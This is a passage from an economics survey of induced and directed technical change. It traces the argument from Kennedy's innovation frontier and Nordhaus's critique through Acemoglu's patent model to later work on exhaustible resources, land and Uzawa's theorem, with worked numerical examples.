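The stability result also depends on whether $g_B$ can be negative. Drandakis and Phelps ruled this out because an invention that makes machines less effective would raise costs for a firm that used enough machines. Solow thought this restriction unwise. At a capital share of 25 percent, firms in the example choose $g_B = -0.33$ and $g_A = 2.14$, which would raise costs only if capital's share of costs were above 87 percent. An inventor who doesn't expect so high a share can ignore that possibility.

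Whether $g_B$ can be negative affects the long-run shares. Suppose households raise their saving from 24 to 32 percent of income, so that the capital-output ratio rises from 3 to 4. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, capital's share falls to 25 percent. If $g_B$ can be negative, $B$ then shrinks by a quarter over time and the share returns to one third. If it cannot, $g_B$ stays at zero, growth returns to 3 percent, and capital's share stays at 25 percent permanently. Progress is purely labor-augmenting in both cases, but in the second the shares depend on the economy's history as well as on the frontier.

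### Samuelson's doubts about the frontier

According to Schlicht (2015), Kennedy's own model had fixed proportions between capital and labor, which means $\sigma = 0$. Von Weizsäcker, Samuelson, and Drandakis and Phelps brought the mechanism into the standard model, where firms can substitute one input for the other, and this raised the question of stability.

Samuelson (1965), in *A Theory of Induced Innovation along Kennedy-Weisäcker Lines*, also raised what Solow calls a deeper problem. Kennedy's frontier does not depend on the shares of labor and capital in costs. But if labor makes up 70 or 80 percent of costs, inventors have many more places to look for labor savings, so it may be easier to cut labor by 1 percent than to cut capital by 1 percent. The frontier would then depend on the shares.

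Solow reports that, in at least one version, this change removes the presumption that progress favors labor. To see how this can happen, suppose that firms face a trade-off between the cost savings $s_K g_B$ and $s_L g_A$ instead of between the growth rates $g_B$ and $g_A$. They pick the point with the largest total saving, and that point doesn't depend on the shares. If it includes some saving on capital, $g_B$ stays positive forever, and the economy never reaches balanced growth unless $\sigma$ is 1.

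Solow found it depressing how hard it would be to get evidence on such questions. The objection is serious because the main result depends on a detail of the frontier that nobody had measured.

### Nordhaus's critique

Work on the theory had already slowed when William Nordhaus of Yale published a critique in 1973 that largely ended it. He objected that the theory assumes the frontier, whose slope at $g_B = 0$ determines the long-run shares of capital and labor. The theory therefore traces the division of income to a number that it does not explain. In the example, capital gets one third because the frontier has a slope of one half there, but that slope was chosen to produce a capital share of one third.

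He also objected that nobody in Kennedy's model pays for research. A firm has to give up one kind of progress to get more of the other, but progress as a whole costs nothing, so the model doesn't explain the overall pace of invention. Tavani and Zamparelli, who study how wages affect innovation, have made the same criticism. In the example, the firm would make the same progress whether it doubled its number of engineers or hired none.

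Acemoglu shows that under perfect competition, firms cannot choose technology to maximize profit as they choose capital and labor. If a firm doubles its capital and labor and also doubles $A$ and $B$, its output quadruples, while its bill for capital and labor only doubles. It would always gain by growing, so no choice maximizes its profit. Competitive payments to capital and labor also use up all of output, which leaves nothing to pay inventors. The economists of the 1960s instead had firms maximize the current rate of cost reduction, and they had no model of competition in which inventors could earn a return.

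Nordhaus's remaining objection is that the frontier in Kennedy's model doesn't move as knowledge accumulates. After a century of 2 percent growth, $A$ is more than seven times its old level while $B$ has not changed. Yet the next 2 percent gain in $A$ is exactly as easy as the first, and a gain in $B$ is as easy as it was at the start. One might expect the easy ways of saving labor to run out, or a century of experience in saving labor to make the next step easier. Solow had already written in 1967 that the frontier could hardly stay fixed in the long run, since research and the internal logic of science would shift it.

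This objection also applies to the stability result. Stiglitz attributes the instability at $\sigma$ above 1 to the assumption that the frontier does not change. If past gains in labor-augmenting technology make further gains harder, firms may turn to capital-augmenting technology even when labor's share is high, which moves the economy back from the extreme. If inventors instead get better at whatever they have practiced, the bias reinforces itself. Strong enough learning could also outweigh the stabilizing effect of cost shares when $\sigma$ is below 1, so complementarity alone does not guarantee stability when the frontier depends on past innovation.

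A later theory still had to assume something about what research can produce, though it could state the assumption openly. It also had to explain who pays for research and how they earn the money back, because otherwise firms have no reason to choose any direction. Acemoglu's models from 1998 on do this with patents, which also make the size of the market for an invention matter. Finally, it had to specify how past inventions affect the cost of new ones, because its long-run prediction would depend on this. Brugger and Gehrke (2016), in *The Neoclassical Approach to Induced Technical Change*, survey the models from Hicks to Acemoglu and still find them unsatisfactory in several respects, though they do not doubt that induced technical change matters for the long-run distribution of income.

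## 1998 to 2005: Acemoglu's derivation from firms' choices

Daron Acemoglu used patents to answer Nordhaus's question about who pays for research. His first such model, in 1998, was about skilled and unskilled workers, neither of whom an economy can accumulate. Acemoglu's *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change* (2003), first circulated as a working paper in 2000, replaces one group with capital.

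Acemoglu wanted to explain two facts together. Labor's share of income in the United States and France shows no trend over about 80 years but varies a lot over periods of ten or twenty years. A Cobb-Douglas production function fits the first fact but rules out the second. He also cites surveys in which most early estimates of $\sigma$ lie between 0.3 and 0.7. With $\sigma$ below 1, the swings are easy to explain, but a stable long-run share requires purely labor-augmenting progress, so he had to explain why firms would choose it.

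### Two sets of patented goods

In the model, firms make final output from a labor-intensive good and a capital-intensive good, with an elasticity of substitution of $\sigma$ between them. Each consists of many intermediate goods. Workers alone make the $n$ labor-intensive intermediates, and machines alone make the $m$ capital-intensive ones. Intermediates of the same kind are imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of $1/(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1.

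All labor-intensive intermediates cost the same to make, so the $L$ workers spread out evenly, with $L/n$ on each. Adding up the intermediates on both sides gives

$$Y_L = n^{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}L, \qquad Y_K = m^{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}K$$

The factor in front of $L$ is the labor-augmenting technology $A$, and the factor in front of $K$ is the capital-augmenting technology $B$. New varieties raise output because diminishing returns set in more slowly when work is spread over more goods. If $\beta$ is one half, both exponents are 1, so $A = n$ and $B = m$. The examples below use this value to keep the arithmetic simple.

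Acemoglu suggests that electricity, plastics and computers were mostly additions to $n$, since they widened the range of tasks that workers can do. He counts coke, the hot blast and the Bessemer process for making steel as capital-augmenting, because they cut the cost of capital and other inputs besides labor.

Whoever invents an intermediate good receives a permanent patent on it and charges $1/\beta$ times the cost of production. The resulting profit per good is

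$$\pi_L = \frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\cdot\frac{wL}{n}, \qquad \pi_K = \frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\cdot\frac{rK}{m}$$

Here $r$ is the interest rate, which equals the rental price of a machine because Acemoglu assumes machines do not wear out. These profits pay for research, which cost nothing in Kennedy's model.

### Where scientists choose to work

A fixed number of scientists, $S$, do all the research. They work on whichever side pays more, $S_L$ of them on labor-intensive goods and $S_K$ on capital-intensive goods:

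$$\frac{dn/dt}{n} = b_L S_L - \mu, \qquad \frac{dm/dt}{m} = b_K S_K - \mu$$

The constants $b_L$ and $b_K$ measure how productive a scientist is on each side, and $\mu$ is the rate at which existing goods become obsolete. Acemoglu also assumes that each scientist becomes less productive as more scientists work on the same side, so scientists change sides gradually instead of all at once.

The left-hand sides are growth rates, so one more scientist finds $b_L n$ new labor-intensive goods a year, where $n$ is the number that already exist. Without this dependence on $n$, growth would slow toward zero if the number of scientists were fixed.

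A scientist's value to a research firm is the number of new goods multiplied by the profit on each. Leaving out the common factor, today's profits give

$$\text{labor side: } b_L\, n\cdot\frac{wL}{n} = b_L\,wL, \qquad \text{capital side: } b_K\, m\cdot\frac{rK}{m} = b_K\,rK$$

The number of goods cancels out of the return to research because, if $n$ doubles, each new good earns half as much but a scientist finds twice as many. The return to research on each input then depends on that input's total income, and the two returns are equal at only one ratio of $rK$ to $wL$. The firms in Kennedy's model also compared cost shares, but here the comparison comes from the profits on patents.

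Each return contains a price and a quantity. Acemoglu calls the influence of the price the price effect, which favors research on expensive inputs, and the influence of the quantity the market-size effect, which favors research on plentiful ones. Each effect enters the return once, and in that sense they are exactly balanced, as his working paper describes them, but they cancel only if $\sigma$ is 1. The market-size effect is stronger if $\sigma$ is above 1, and the price effect is stronger if $\sigma$ is below 1, in which case a larger capital stock makes capital research less profitable relative to labor research.

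Cotton is an example of the second case. Acemoglu's lectures report Hanlon's 2014 study of the American Civil War, which cut off much of Britain's supply of American cotton. Indian cotton became relatively abundant, and British inventors patented many machines that appear to have been designed for it. Hanlon estimated an elasticity of substitution above 1 between the two kinds of cotton, and the relative price of Indian cotton rose despite its abundance.

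### Why only labor-augmenting progress lasts

A patent is worth the discounted sum of its future profits, and these grow at different speeds on the two sides. On a balanced growth path, $rK$ grows at the rate $g$ and $m$ is constant, so the profit on a capital-intensive good also grows at $g$. The wage bill grows at $g$ too, but new labor-intensive goods keep dividing it into smaller pieces. With $\beta$ at one half, the profit on each one stays constant. Scientists are then indifferent between the two sides when

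$$\frac{rK}{wL} = \frac{b_L}{b_K}\cdot\frac{r+\mu-g}{r+\mu}$$

Suppose an economy has 100 scientists and a constant workforce. Each scientist can add 0.05 percent a year to the number of capital-intensive goods or 0.0375 percent to the number of labor-intensive goods, and 1 percent of all goods become obsolete each year. If 20 scientists work on capital-intensive goods, they add 1 percent a year, which offsets obsolescence and keeps $B$ constant. The other 80 add 3 percent a year to $n$, so $A$ grows by 2 percent a year after obsolescence. With an interest rate of 5 percent, the right-hand side is $0.75 \cdot 4/6 = 0.5$. Capital therefore receives one third of the combined income of capital and labor, which excludes the income of scientists and patent holders.

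So a balanced path exists, and capital research continues on it but makes no net progress. Acemoglu then shows that, with $\sigma$ below 1, the economy can't settle into any other kind of growth. Consumption can grow at a constant rate only if the interest rate is constant, and the interest rate is proportional to $B$ times the price of the capital-intensive good.

If $B$ kept rising, the price of the capital-intensive good would have to keep falling, which means that effective capital would become ever more plentiful relative to effective labor. With $\sigma$ below 1, capital's share of income would shrink toward zero. Scientists would then leave capital research, and $B$ would fall. If $B$ instead kept falling, capital's share would grow until scientists returned and raised $B$. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so $B$ must be constant.

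Growth also can't speed up forever, because effective labor limits output when $\sigma$ is below 1, and the number of scientists limits the growth of effective labor. Acemoglu could not rule out endless cycles, except when households care only about total consumption, not its timing.

The long-run income shares are unique only if goods become obsolete. If they never do, $B$ can't fall, and research on labor only has to be at least as profitable as research on capital. Many different income shares satisfy this condition, so the long-run division of income depends on where the economy started. The 1960s models had the same dependence on starting conditions when Drandakis and Phelps ruled out negative capital-augmenting progress.

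### A shock to the capital share

Suppose a war destroys a quarter of the machines in the example economy, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. Capital becomes scarce, so its share of income rises from 33 to 40 percent and the interest rate from 5 to 7.2 percent. These changes make research on capital more profitable.

Suppose households keep saving the same fraction of output and scientists choose as if today's shares will last. Scientists working on the same side don't make one another less productive, so all 100 move to the capital side. $B$ grows by 4 percent a year, and $A$ shrinks by 1 percent because nobody replaces the obsolete labor-intensive goods.

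| | Capital share | Interest rate | $B$ | Scientists on capital research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 33% | 5.0% | 100 | 20 |
| Just after | 40% | 7.2% | 100 | 100 |
| 4 years later | 33% | 5.8% | 117 | 16 |
| 60 years later | 33% | 5.4% | 108 | 18 |
| Long run | 33% | 5.0% | 100 | 20 |

Capital's share recovers in about four years. By then $B$ has overshot, and it takes generations to return because it falls only by decaying when too few scientists work to maintain it. The timing would differ in Acemoglu's model, where households save more while the interest rate is high and scientists look ahead.

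If $\sigma$ were 2, the same war would lower capital's share to 30 percent. All the scientists would switch to labor-augmenting research, and capital's share would keep falling toward zero. The balanced path is unstable for $\sigma$ above 1, as in the models of the 1960s. An economy that starts with too much effective capital ends up with all its research on capital, and its growth accelerates without limit.

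Acemoglu's lectures apply this case to energy. Fossil fuels and renewables are close substitutes, and research on one does little to improve the other. Research then concentrates on whichever technology starts well ahead, unless policy intervenes.

### Taxes, wages and savings

In Acemoglu's model, the long-run shares depend on the conditions of research, so policies that permanently change the shares in the standard model may have no lasting effect on them. Suppose a government taxes income from capital at 20 percent. Growth is still 2 percent, so households still require a return of 5 percent after tax, and the interest rate before tax has to rise to 6.25 percent. If $B$ could not change, capital would become scarcer until its share had risen from 33 to 37 percent. In Acemoglu's model, $B$ rises by 25 percent, capital per unit of effective labor falls by 20 percent, and the share returns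 to 33 percent.

Acemoglu reached a different result for the same tax in the working paper. He concentrated on the case without obsolescence, in which the extra capital-augmenting technology never disappears, so labor's share ends up higher than before.

He also used the model to interpret European labor markets after the late 1960s. The economist Olivier Blanchard had documented that unemployment and labor's share rose together at first, and that in the 1980s labor's share fell sharply while unemployment kept rising. Suppose a minimum wage, set as a fraction of the income of capital and labor, rises by 10 percent relative to that income. In the example economy, employment immediately falls by 7 percent and labor's share rises from 66.7 to 68.2 percent. Scientists then move away from capital research, and this shift favors capital because $\sigma$ is below 1. In the long run, labor's share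 returns to 66.7 percent and employment is 9 percent lower. The model's rise in labor's share is much smaller than the sharp movements in Europe, but the order of events matches.

Acemoglu also claims that a change in how much households save has only a small effect on the long-run shares. The claim depends on growth being slow compared with the interest rate. If households in the example become more patient and the interest rate falls from 5 to 4 percent, capital's share drops to 31 percent, compared with 30 percent if $B$ were fixed. The model removes only about a third of the effect.

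### State dependence

All of this relies on the assumption that a scientist's output on each side is proportional to the number of goods already invented on that side. Acemoglu calls this state dependence, because the relative cost of the two kinds of research depends on the state of technology. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2002) discusses the possible forms of the innovation possibilities frontier in more detail, and his lectures use a version that covers the whole range:

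$$\frac{dn}{dt} = b_L\, n^{\frac{1+d}{2}}\, m^{\frac{1-d}{2}}\, S_L, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = b_K\, n^{\frac{1-d}{2}}\, m^{\frac{1+d}{2}}\, S_K$$

The number $d$ measures the degree of state dependence. At $d = 1$, past work on one side helps only that side, as in the 2003 model without obsolescence. At $d = 0$, an invention on either side makes research on both sides easier by the same proportion. Multiplying by the profits per good, as before, gives the relative return to capital research:

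$$\frac{b_K}{b_L}\cdot\frac{rK}{wL}\cdot\left(\frac{n}{m}\right)^{1-d}$$

At $d = 1$ the last factor disappears and only the income shares matter. For any smaller $d$, purely labor-augmenting progress makes capital research steadily more attractive, because each of the few capital-intensive goods earns a large profit and a scientist's ability to find more of them hasn't fallen behind in proportion. If $d$ is 0.5 and $n$ grows by 2 percent a year while $m$ is constant, the relative return doubles in 70 years if income shares don't change. Some scientists go back to capital research, $B$ starts to grow, and the economy never reaches balanced growth.

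The next table shows how far progress tilts toward labor when capital per worker grows by 2 percent a year and $\sigma$ is 0.5, as long as both kinds of research continue and scientists compare current profits:

| State dependence $d$ | How much faster $A$ grows than $B$, per year | Capital share after 100 years, starting from 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 points | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 points | 20% |
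| 0.9 | 1.8 points | 29% |
| 1 | 2.0 points | 33% |

Progress favors labor in every row, which requires only that capital and labor are complements and that capital per worker grows. Income shares stay constant only in the last row, but they change slowly if $d$ is slightly below 1. At $d = 0.9$, capital's share falls by only four percentage points in a century.

Acemoglu shows the same failure in a version where firms spend final output on research instead of hiring scientists. The cost of an invention then does not depend on past inventions, so $m$ grows along with $K$ and no balanced path exists. His main result still holds, however, if research firms compete with factories for the same workers, or if inventors improve the quality of existing machines instead of adding new goods.

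State dependence also affects stability, since innovation that augments one input makes further innovation for that input easier. The economy returns to its balanced path only if $\sigma < 1/d$. Because $d$ is at most 1, complementary inputs always meet this condition, and at $d = 1$ only they do.

Evidence on $d$ is thin. Acemoglu points to research by Trajtenberg, Henderson and Jaffe, who found that inventors tend to cite patents from their own industry. That suggests some state dependence between industries, but patent records do not show whether an invention augments labor or capital. In his 2003 conclusion, Acemoglu concedes that the results hold only for "a very specific form of the innovation possibilities frontier" and leaves the reasons for that form to later work.

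### Errors in the proofs

Li, Bental and Tang (2025), in *Comment on Acemoglu "Labor- and Capital-augmenting technical change"*, found a mistake in a lemma on which several of Acemoglu's proofs rely. The lemma concerns the value of a capital patent relative to that of a labor patent. Each value is a sum of discounted profits over time, and Acemoglu replaced the ratio of the two sums with the sum of the yearly ratios. If both patents earn the same profit every year for ten years, the ratio of the sums is 1, but the sum of the ratios is 10.

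They reprove the affected results and find that, provided investment is positive, the balanced path still exists, is unique and has purely labor-augmenting progress.

Their criticism of the stability results is less clear-cut. Acemoglu has no equation for how scientists move between the two sides when the economy is off its balanced path. Li and colleagues add one, in which scientists move gradually toward the better-paid side, and faster when the pay gap is larger. They conclude that the balanced path is "saddle-stable" whether $\sigma$ is below or above 1.

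This doesn't contradict Acemoglu, because a saddle has some directions that lead to the resting point and others that lead away. In the simplified case where households don't care about the timing of consumption, the system has two variables, the allocation of scientists and $B$, and the starting values of both are inherited from the past. Li and colleagues find that the resting point is fully locally stable for $\sigma$ below 1 but only a saddle for $\sigma$ above 1, so in the second case the economy converges only from special combinations of the two variables.

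Acemoglu's free-entry condition also implies that scientists earn the same in both fields whenever both are active, on the balanced path or off it. Li and colleagues read it as holding only on the path. They accept that his result for the simplified case is correct if pay is always equal. They still disagree with him about how quickly scientists change fields, and gradual movement is the more realistic assumption.

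Li and colleagues' more important objection is to Acemoglu's intuition that the result holds because capital can be accumulated and labor cannot. They reply that this explains why progress favors labor, but not why it stops augmenting capital altogether. They attribute that to the supply of capital. In the long run, households supply as much capital as firms want at a fixed interest rate, so capital never becomes scarce enough for firms to economize on it.

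In a simplified version in Acemoglu's textbook and lectures, the capital stock grows at a given rate, whatever the return on it. Li's *A Proof of the Invalidity of Proposition 15.12 in Acemoglu(2009)* (2016) shows that technical progress in this version is purely labor-augmenting only if the number of scientists happens to have one particular value.

To check this, suppose capital grows by 1 percent a year in the example economy, with no obsolescence. If all 100 scientists worked on labor, $A$ would grow by 3.75 percent, effective capital would grow more slowly than effective labor, and capital's share would rise until some scientists switched to capital research. Effective capital and effective labor grow at the same rate when about 31 scientists work on capital, with $B$ growing by 1.6 percent a year and $A$ by 2.6 percent. Labor research alone would match the growth of capital only if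 there were about 27 scientists in total. With 100 scientists, progress augments both inputs forever, as in Solow's example from 1967.

### Is the result built into the model?

Acemoglu had partly anticipated Irmen's objection that Uzawa's theorem makes the result an artifact of such models. He wrote that the lack of net capital-augmenting progress on a balanced path is not surprising, and that the important finding is that such a path exists even though firms are free to pursue capital-augmenting progress.

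Acemoglu's failed variants support him. The version without state dependence has the same accumulation of capital and the same constant returns, yet it has no balanced path, so the theorem is still true but does not apply. The structure that Irmen identifies therefore determines what a steady state must look like, but whether the economy has one depends on the assumptions about research.

Irmen also cites a study by Klump, McAdam and Willman. According to his summary, it confirms that in the United States from 1953 to 1998, capital-augmenting progress faded out while labor-augmenting progress drove growth. That fits Acemoglu's model, but it would also fit any other theory that leads to the same steady state.

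### A distribution of ideas

In 2005 Charles Jones offered another explanation, in which the distribution of ideas makes the long-run production function Cobb-Douglas. His reasoning can be illustrated with techniques that allow no substitution between capital and labor. Each technique is a pair of numbers $A$ and $B$, and a firm using it produces the smaller of $BK$ and $AL$.

Suppose that the best techniques known at a given time satisfy

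$$A^{2/3}B^{1/3} = T$$

so that a firm can have a high $A$ or a high $B$, but not both. The firm picks the technique for which $BK = AL$, because otherwise some machines or workers would be idle. Its output is then

$$Y = (BK)^{1/3}(AL)^{2/3} = T\,K^{1/3}L^{2/3}$$

With $T = 1$ and one machine per worker, the firm chooses $A = B = 1$ and each worker produces 1. With eight machines per worker, it chooses $A = 2$ and $B = \tfrac14$, and each worker produces 2. $\sigma$ is 0 within a technique and 1 once firms have time to change techniques.

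A frontier of this shape arises if good ideas follow a power law. Suppose firms draw many techniques at random, the chance of finding an $A$ above some high level $a$ is proportional to $a^{-2}$, and the chance of finding a $B$ above $b$ is independently proportional to $b^{-1}$. The expected number of techniques that exceed both levels is then proportional to the number of draws divided by $a^2b$. Setting this number equal to 1 gives the frontier above, along which $a^2b$ is constant. As people find more ideas, $T$ rises.

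Labor-augmenting progress follows without any calculation by inventors. Since $BK = Y$, the $B$ of the technique in use equals $Y/K$, which is constant on a balanced path. $A$ equals output per worker, $Y/L$, and grows with it. Firms could adopt techniques with a higher $B$, but because capital grows with output, they use every improvement to raise $A$.

This explanation needs no state dependence, and a long-run elasticity of 1 is enough to keep the income shares stable. It is also consistent with Acemoglu's medium-run swings, since firms are tied to their techniques in the short run. But it requires ideas to follow a particular distribution, whose two exponents determine the shares of capital and labor. Nordhaus complained that Kennedy's theory traces the division of income to a number nobody has explained, and the same complaint applies to these exponents. If the distribution had a thinner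 tail than a power law, very high values of $A$ would become increasingly hard to find, and the long-run production function would not be Cobb-Douglas.

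## 2008 to 2023: Exhaustible resources and land as the input that cannot be accumulated

If technical progress augments labor because labor cannot be accumulated from output, it should also augment other inputs with that property. Oil and metal ores are a harder case than labor, because using them shrinks the stock. Di Maria and Valente (2008), in *Hicks meets Hotelling*, replaced labor with such a resource in Acemoglu's 2003 model and worked out which input firms would augment.

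Since the 1970s, resource economists had studied whether an economy that depends on a finite resource can sustain its consumption forever. In most of their models it can, provided that technical progress raises the productivity of the resource fast enough, but the models simply assumed such progress. Some did so implicitly by using a Cobb-Douglas production function. If the resource has an exponent of 0.1, progress that raises all output by 0.5 percent a year is equivalent to resource-augmenting progress of 5 percent a year.

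Suppose instead that inventors augment only capital and $\sigma$ is below 1. A ton of ore can then yield only a limited amount of output, however many machines work on it, so output falls toward zero as the ore runs out. Whether the models were too optimistic therefore depended on which kind of progress firms would choose.

### Capital and a finite stock of ore

In Di Maria and Valente's model, output comes from capital $K$ and a flow $R$ of extracted ore:

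$$Y = \left[\gamma (BK)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)(MR)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad \sigma < 1$$

Here $M$ is the resource-augmenting technology. As in Acemoglu's model, $B$ and $M$ rise when scientists invent new intermediate goods, and past research on either technology makes further research on that technology easier. Machines do not wear out, so $dK/dt = Y - C$. The stock of ore, $H$, only shrinks, with $dH/dt = -R$.

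Mine owners decide when to extract, which costs them nothing. They can sell a ton today and earn interest on the money, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. If they expected the price $q$ to rise more slowly than the interest rate $r$, they would all sell now, and if they expected it to rise faster, they would all wait. They extract some ore in every year only if the price rises at the interest rate:

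$$\frac{dq/dt}{q} = r$$

The economist Harold Hotelling published this rule in 1931.

Competition links the prices of the two inputs to technology:

$$r = \beta\,p_K B, \qquad q = \beta\,p_R M$$

Here $p_K$ and $p_R$ are the prices of the capital-intensive and resource-intensive goods, and $\beta$ determines the patent holders' markup, as before. If $M$ grows more slowly than the ore price, $p_R$ has to rise. It rises only if the effective resource becomes scarcer relative to effective capital. Writing $x$ for the ratio $BK/MR$ and $s_K$ for the share of output that goes to capital-intensive goods, their equation for this ratio becomes

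$$g_x = \frac{\sigma}{s_K}\,(r - g_M)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $s_K = 0.36$ and an interest rate of 5 percent, progress in $M$ of 4 percent a year would let $x$ rise by 1.4 percent a year.

Di Maria and Valente define balanced growth as a path on which every variable grows at a constant rate, including technology and prices. With $\sigma$ below 1, this requires a constant $x$, so $g_M$ must equal $r$. A constant $x$ also fixes $p_K$, and since $r$ is constant, $B$ must be constant as well. The result is

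$$g_B = 0, \qquad g_M = r$$

Technical progress augments only the resource, and its rate equals the interest rate. The derivation uses only the choices of firms and mine owners, so the result holds for any saving behavior and any research technology that allow balanced growth.

Suppose households discount the future at 2 percent a year and $M$ grows by 5 percent. With the preferences in the model, consumption and output both grow at the interest rate minus the discount rate, which is 3 percent, while extraction falls by 2 percent a year. The rule from Uzawa's theorem gives the same growth rate for $M$, since output growth minus the growth of the input is $3 - (-2) = 5$ percent.

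Owners in this economy extract 2 percent of the remaining ore each year, so the ore never runs out. After a century, 14 percent of the ore is left, output is 20 times as high, and output per ton of ore used is about 150 times as high as at the start. The model sets no upper limit on output per ton, which is a strong assumption for metals and fuels.

Resource-augmenting progress must also be fast enough to keep consumption from falling. If $M$ grew by only 1.5 percent a year, the interest rate would be 1.5 percent and consumption would fall by 0.5 percent a year. In the capital-labor model with a constant workforce, consumption can stay level even without progress. Di Maria and Valente conclude that the older resource models were not biased toward optimism. They are right about the direction of progress, but in their model its pace depends on the productivity of scientists.

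### Why the resource must be hard to replace

To show that an economy would reach this path, Di Maria and Valente add Acemoglu's research equations. Suppose there are 100 scientists, 1 percent of intermediate goods become obsolete each year, and $\beta$ is one half. Each scientist can add 0.05 percent a year to the number of capital-intensive goods or 0.075 percent to the number of resource-intensive goods. If 20 scientists maintain $B$, the other 80 raise $M$ by 5 percent a year, net of obsolescence. Both kinds of research pay equally when capital receives 36 percent of the combined income of capital and ore.

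With $\sigma$ below 1, scientists respond to the income shares as in Acemoglu's model, so the balanced path is unique and economies that start near it converge to it. With $\sigma$ above 1, Di Maria and Valente expect that an economy may have several long-run paths, some with permanent capital-augmenting progress.

They defend the assumption that $\sigma$ is below 1 on two grounds. An exhaustible resource threatens future consumption only if production cannot do without it, and most available estimates put the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs below 1. They cite Edwin van der Werf's estimates for 12 countries and seven industries, which range from 0.15 to 0.62. They add that replacing all exhaustible resources should be harder still than replacing energy alone.

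In the example, ore receives 64 percent of the income of the two inputs because the model leaves out workers. In the estimates Casey and Horii collect for the United States, land, energy and other natural resources together receive about 8 or 9 percent of income. A realistic model therefore needs at least three inputs.

Di Maria and Valente conjecture that if their result were extended to capital, labor and an exhaustible resource, technical progress would augment the resource at the interest rate, labor at a lower positive rate, and capital not at all. With output growing by 3 percent, labor growing by 1 percent and extraction falling by 2 percent, the rates would be 5 percent for the resource, 2 percent for labor and zero for capital. Casey and Horii's multi-input version of Uzawa's theorem gives the same rates. Under their generalized theorem, other combinations can also be consistent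 with balanced growth.

### Balanced growth with capital-augmenting progress

Casey and Horii started from a conflict between the two-input theorem and American data. From 1960 to 2020, income, consumption and capital per person grew at roughly the same steady rate, while the price of investment goods fell by 0.8 percent a year relative to that of consumption goods. In a model that measures capital in units of output, this fall counts as capital-augmenting progress. The theorem allows such progress only if $\sigma$ is 1, but they take 0.6 as the best estimate of $\sigma$.

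Their solution involves the other inputs. Let output be $Y = F(K, X_1, \dots, X_J;\ t)$ with constant returns, and suppose that capital has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 with some of the $X$'s. Capital and those inputs can then form a composite:

$$Z = (BK)^{\alpha}\,(A_1X_1)^{\xi_1}(A_2X_2)^{\xi_2}\cdots$$

The exponents are the inputs' shares of the composite's income and add up to one. The theorem shows that, on a balanced growth path, an unchanging function of $Z$ and the remaining effective inputs gives the right output for any growth rates that satisfy two conditions. The first is that the composite grows as fast as output:

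$$\alpha\,(g + g_B) + \sum_j \xi_j\,(g_{X_j} + g_{A_j}) = g$$

The second condition is that the technology augmenting each input outside the composite grows at the usual rate, $g$ minus the input's own growth rate. If no input has an elasticity of substitution of 1 with capital, the composite is just capital, $\alpha$ is 1, and the first condition reduces to $g_B = 0$.

Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year, labor by 1 percent and land not at all. Capital receives 27 percent of income, land 9 percent and labor 64 percent. Capital and land have an elasticity of 1, so they form the composite, with exponents of 0.75 and 0.25. The elasticity between the composite and labor is below 1. Progress must still augment labor by 2 percent a year, while capital and land have to satisfy

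$$0.75\,g_B + 0.25\,g_X = 0.75$$

where $g_X$ is now the rate of land-augmenting progress. Three of the solutions are:

| Capital-augmenting progress | Land-augmenting progress | Labor-augmenting progress | Growth of effective capital | Growth of effective land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 2% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 0% |

The first row is the case covered by the ordinary multi-input theorem, with no capital-augmenting progress. In the last row, land technology never improves, and capital-augmenting progress makes up for the fixed amount of land. Output growth in that row is $0.27\cdot 4 + 0.09\cdot 0 + 0.64\cdot 3 = 3$ percent, the same as in the other rows.

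Growth stays constant because the income shares stay constant. If the elasticity between capital and land were 0.5 and effective capital kept growing 4 points faster than effective land, the ratio of capital income to land income would fall from 3 to 1 to about 0.4 to 1 in 50 years. At an elasticity of 1, the ratio never changes, so capital can grow faster than output without changing the income shares, even though capital and labor are complements.

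Casey and Horii calibrate this model to American data. The third input, which combines land and fossil energy, receives 9 percent of income, capital 28.5 percent, and labor 62.5 percent. The third input grows by 0.38 percent a year because energy use rises while the amount of land stays fixed. They estimate capital-augmenting progress at 0.8 percent a year from price data, and the first condition then implies resource-augmenting progress of only 0.04 percent a year. Under the ordinary theorem, that rate would be about 2.5 percent.

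They infer the 0.04 percent from the condition rather than measure it. Because capital's exponent is about three times as large as the resources', an error of 0.1 percentage points in capital-augmenting progress changes the inferred figure by about 0.3 points. The calibration shows that a balanced path of this kind can fit the data, but it is weak evidence that progress in using land and energy has been close to zero.

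The calibrated model also predicts that labor's share is constant when machine prices follow their long-run trend and falls when machines are more expensive than the trend implies. If capital-augmenting technology is 10 percent below its trend, labor's share is 61 percent instead of 62.5 percent. Machine prices were unusually high in the early 1980s, and labor's share was below its average in that decade. The model accounts for the swings in labor's share between 1960 and 2000 but not for the steep fall since then, because machine prices have been close to their trend.

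### Does any input have an elasticity of 1 with capital?

Casey and Horii admit that the puzzle remains if no such input exists. They suggest that the mistake would then be assuming that one production function can describe total output, since new kinds of machines keep replacing old ones.

Their evidence for land comes mostly from housing, where estimates of the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs are often close to 1, but housing may not behave like the rest of the economy. For energy, they cite Koetse and colleagues' survey of earlier estimates, which finds long-run elasticities of substitution between energy and capital very close to 1 for North America and around 0.8 for Europe, though the European data do not rule out 1.

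Casey and Horii also cite van der Werf, whose estimates Di Maria and Valente used to argue for a low elasticity of substitution. His results depend on how he groups the inputs. When he combines capital with energy first and then adds labor, the elasticity between capital and energy is close to 1. When he combines capital with labor first, energy is hard to replace, and this grouping fits his data better. If the elasticity between capital and energy is 1, Di Maria and Valente's model with energy as its resource becomes Cobb-Douglas and makes no prediction about the direction of progress. If it is well below 1, Casey and Horii cannot use energy to explain capital-augmenting progress.

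Casey and Horii report that many studies find almost no substitution between energy and other inputs in the short run but much more over longer periods. Uzawa's theorem concerns the long run, when firms can also replace their techniques.

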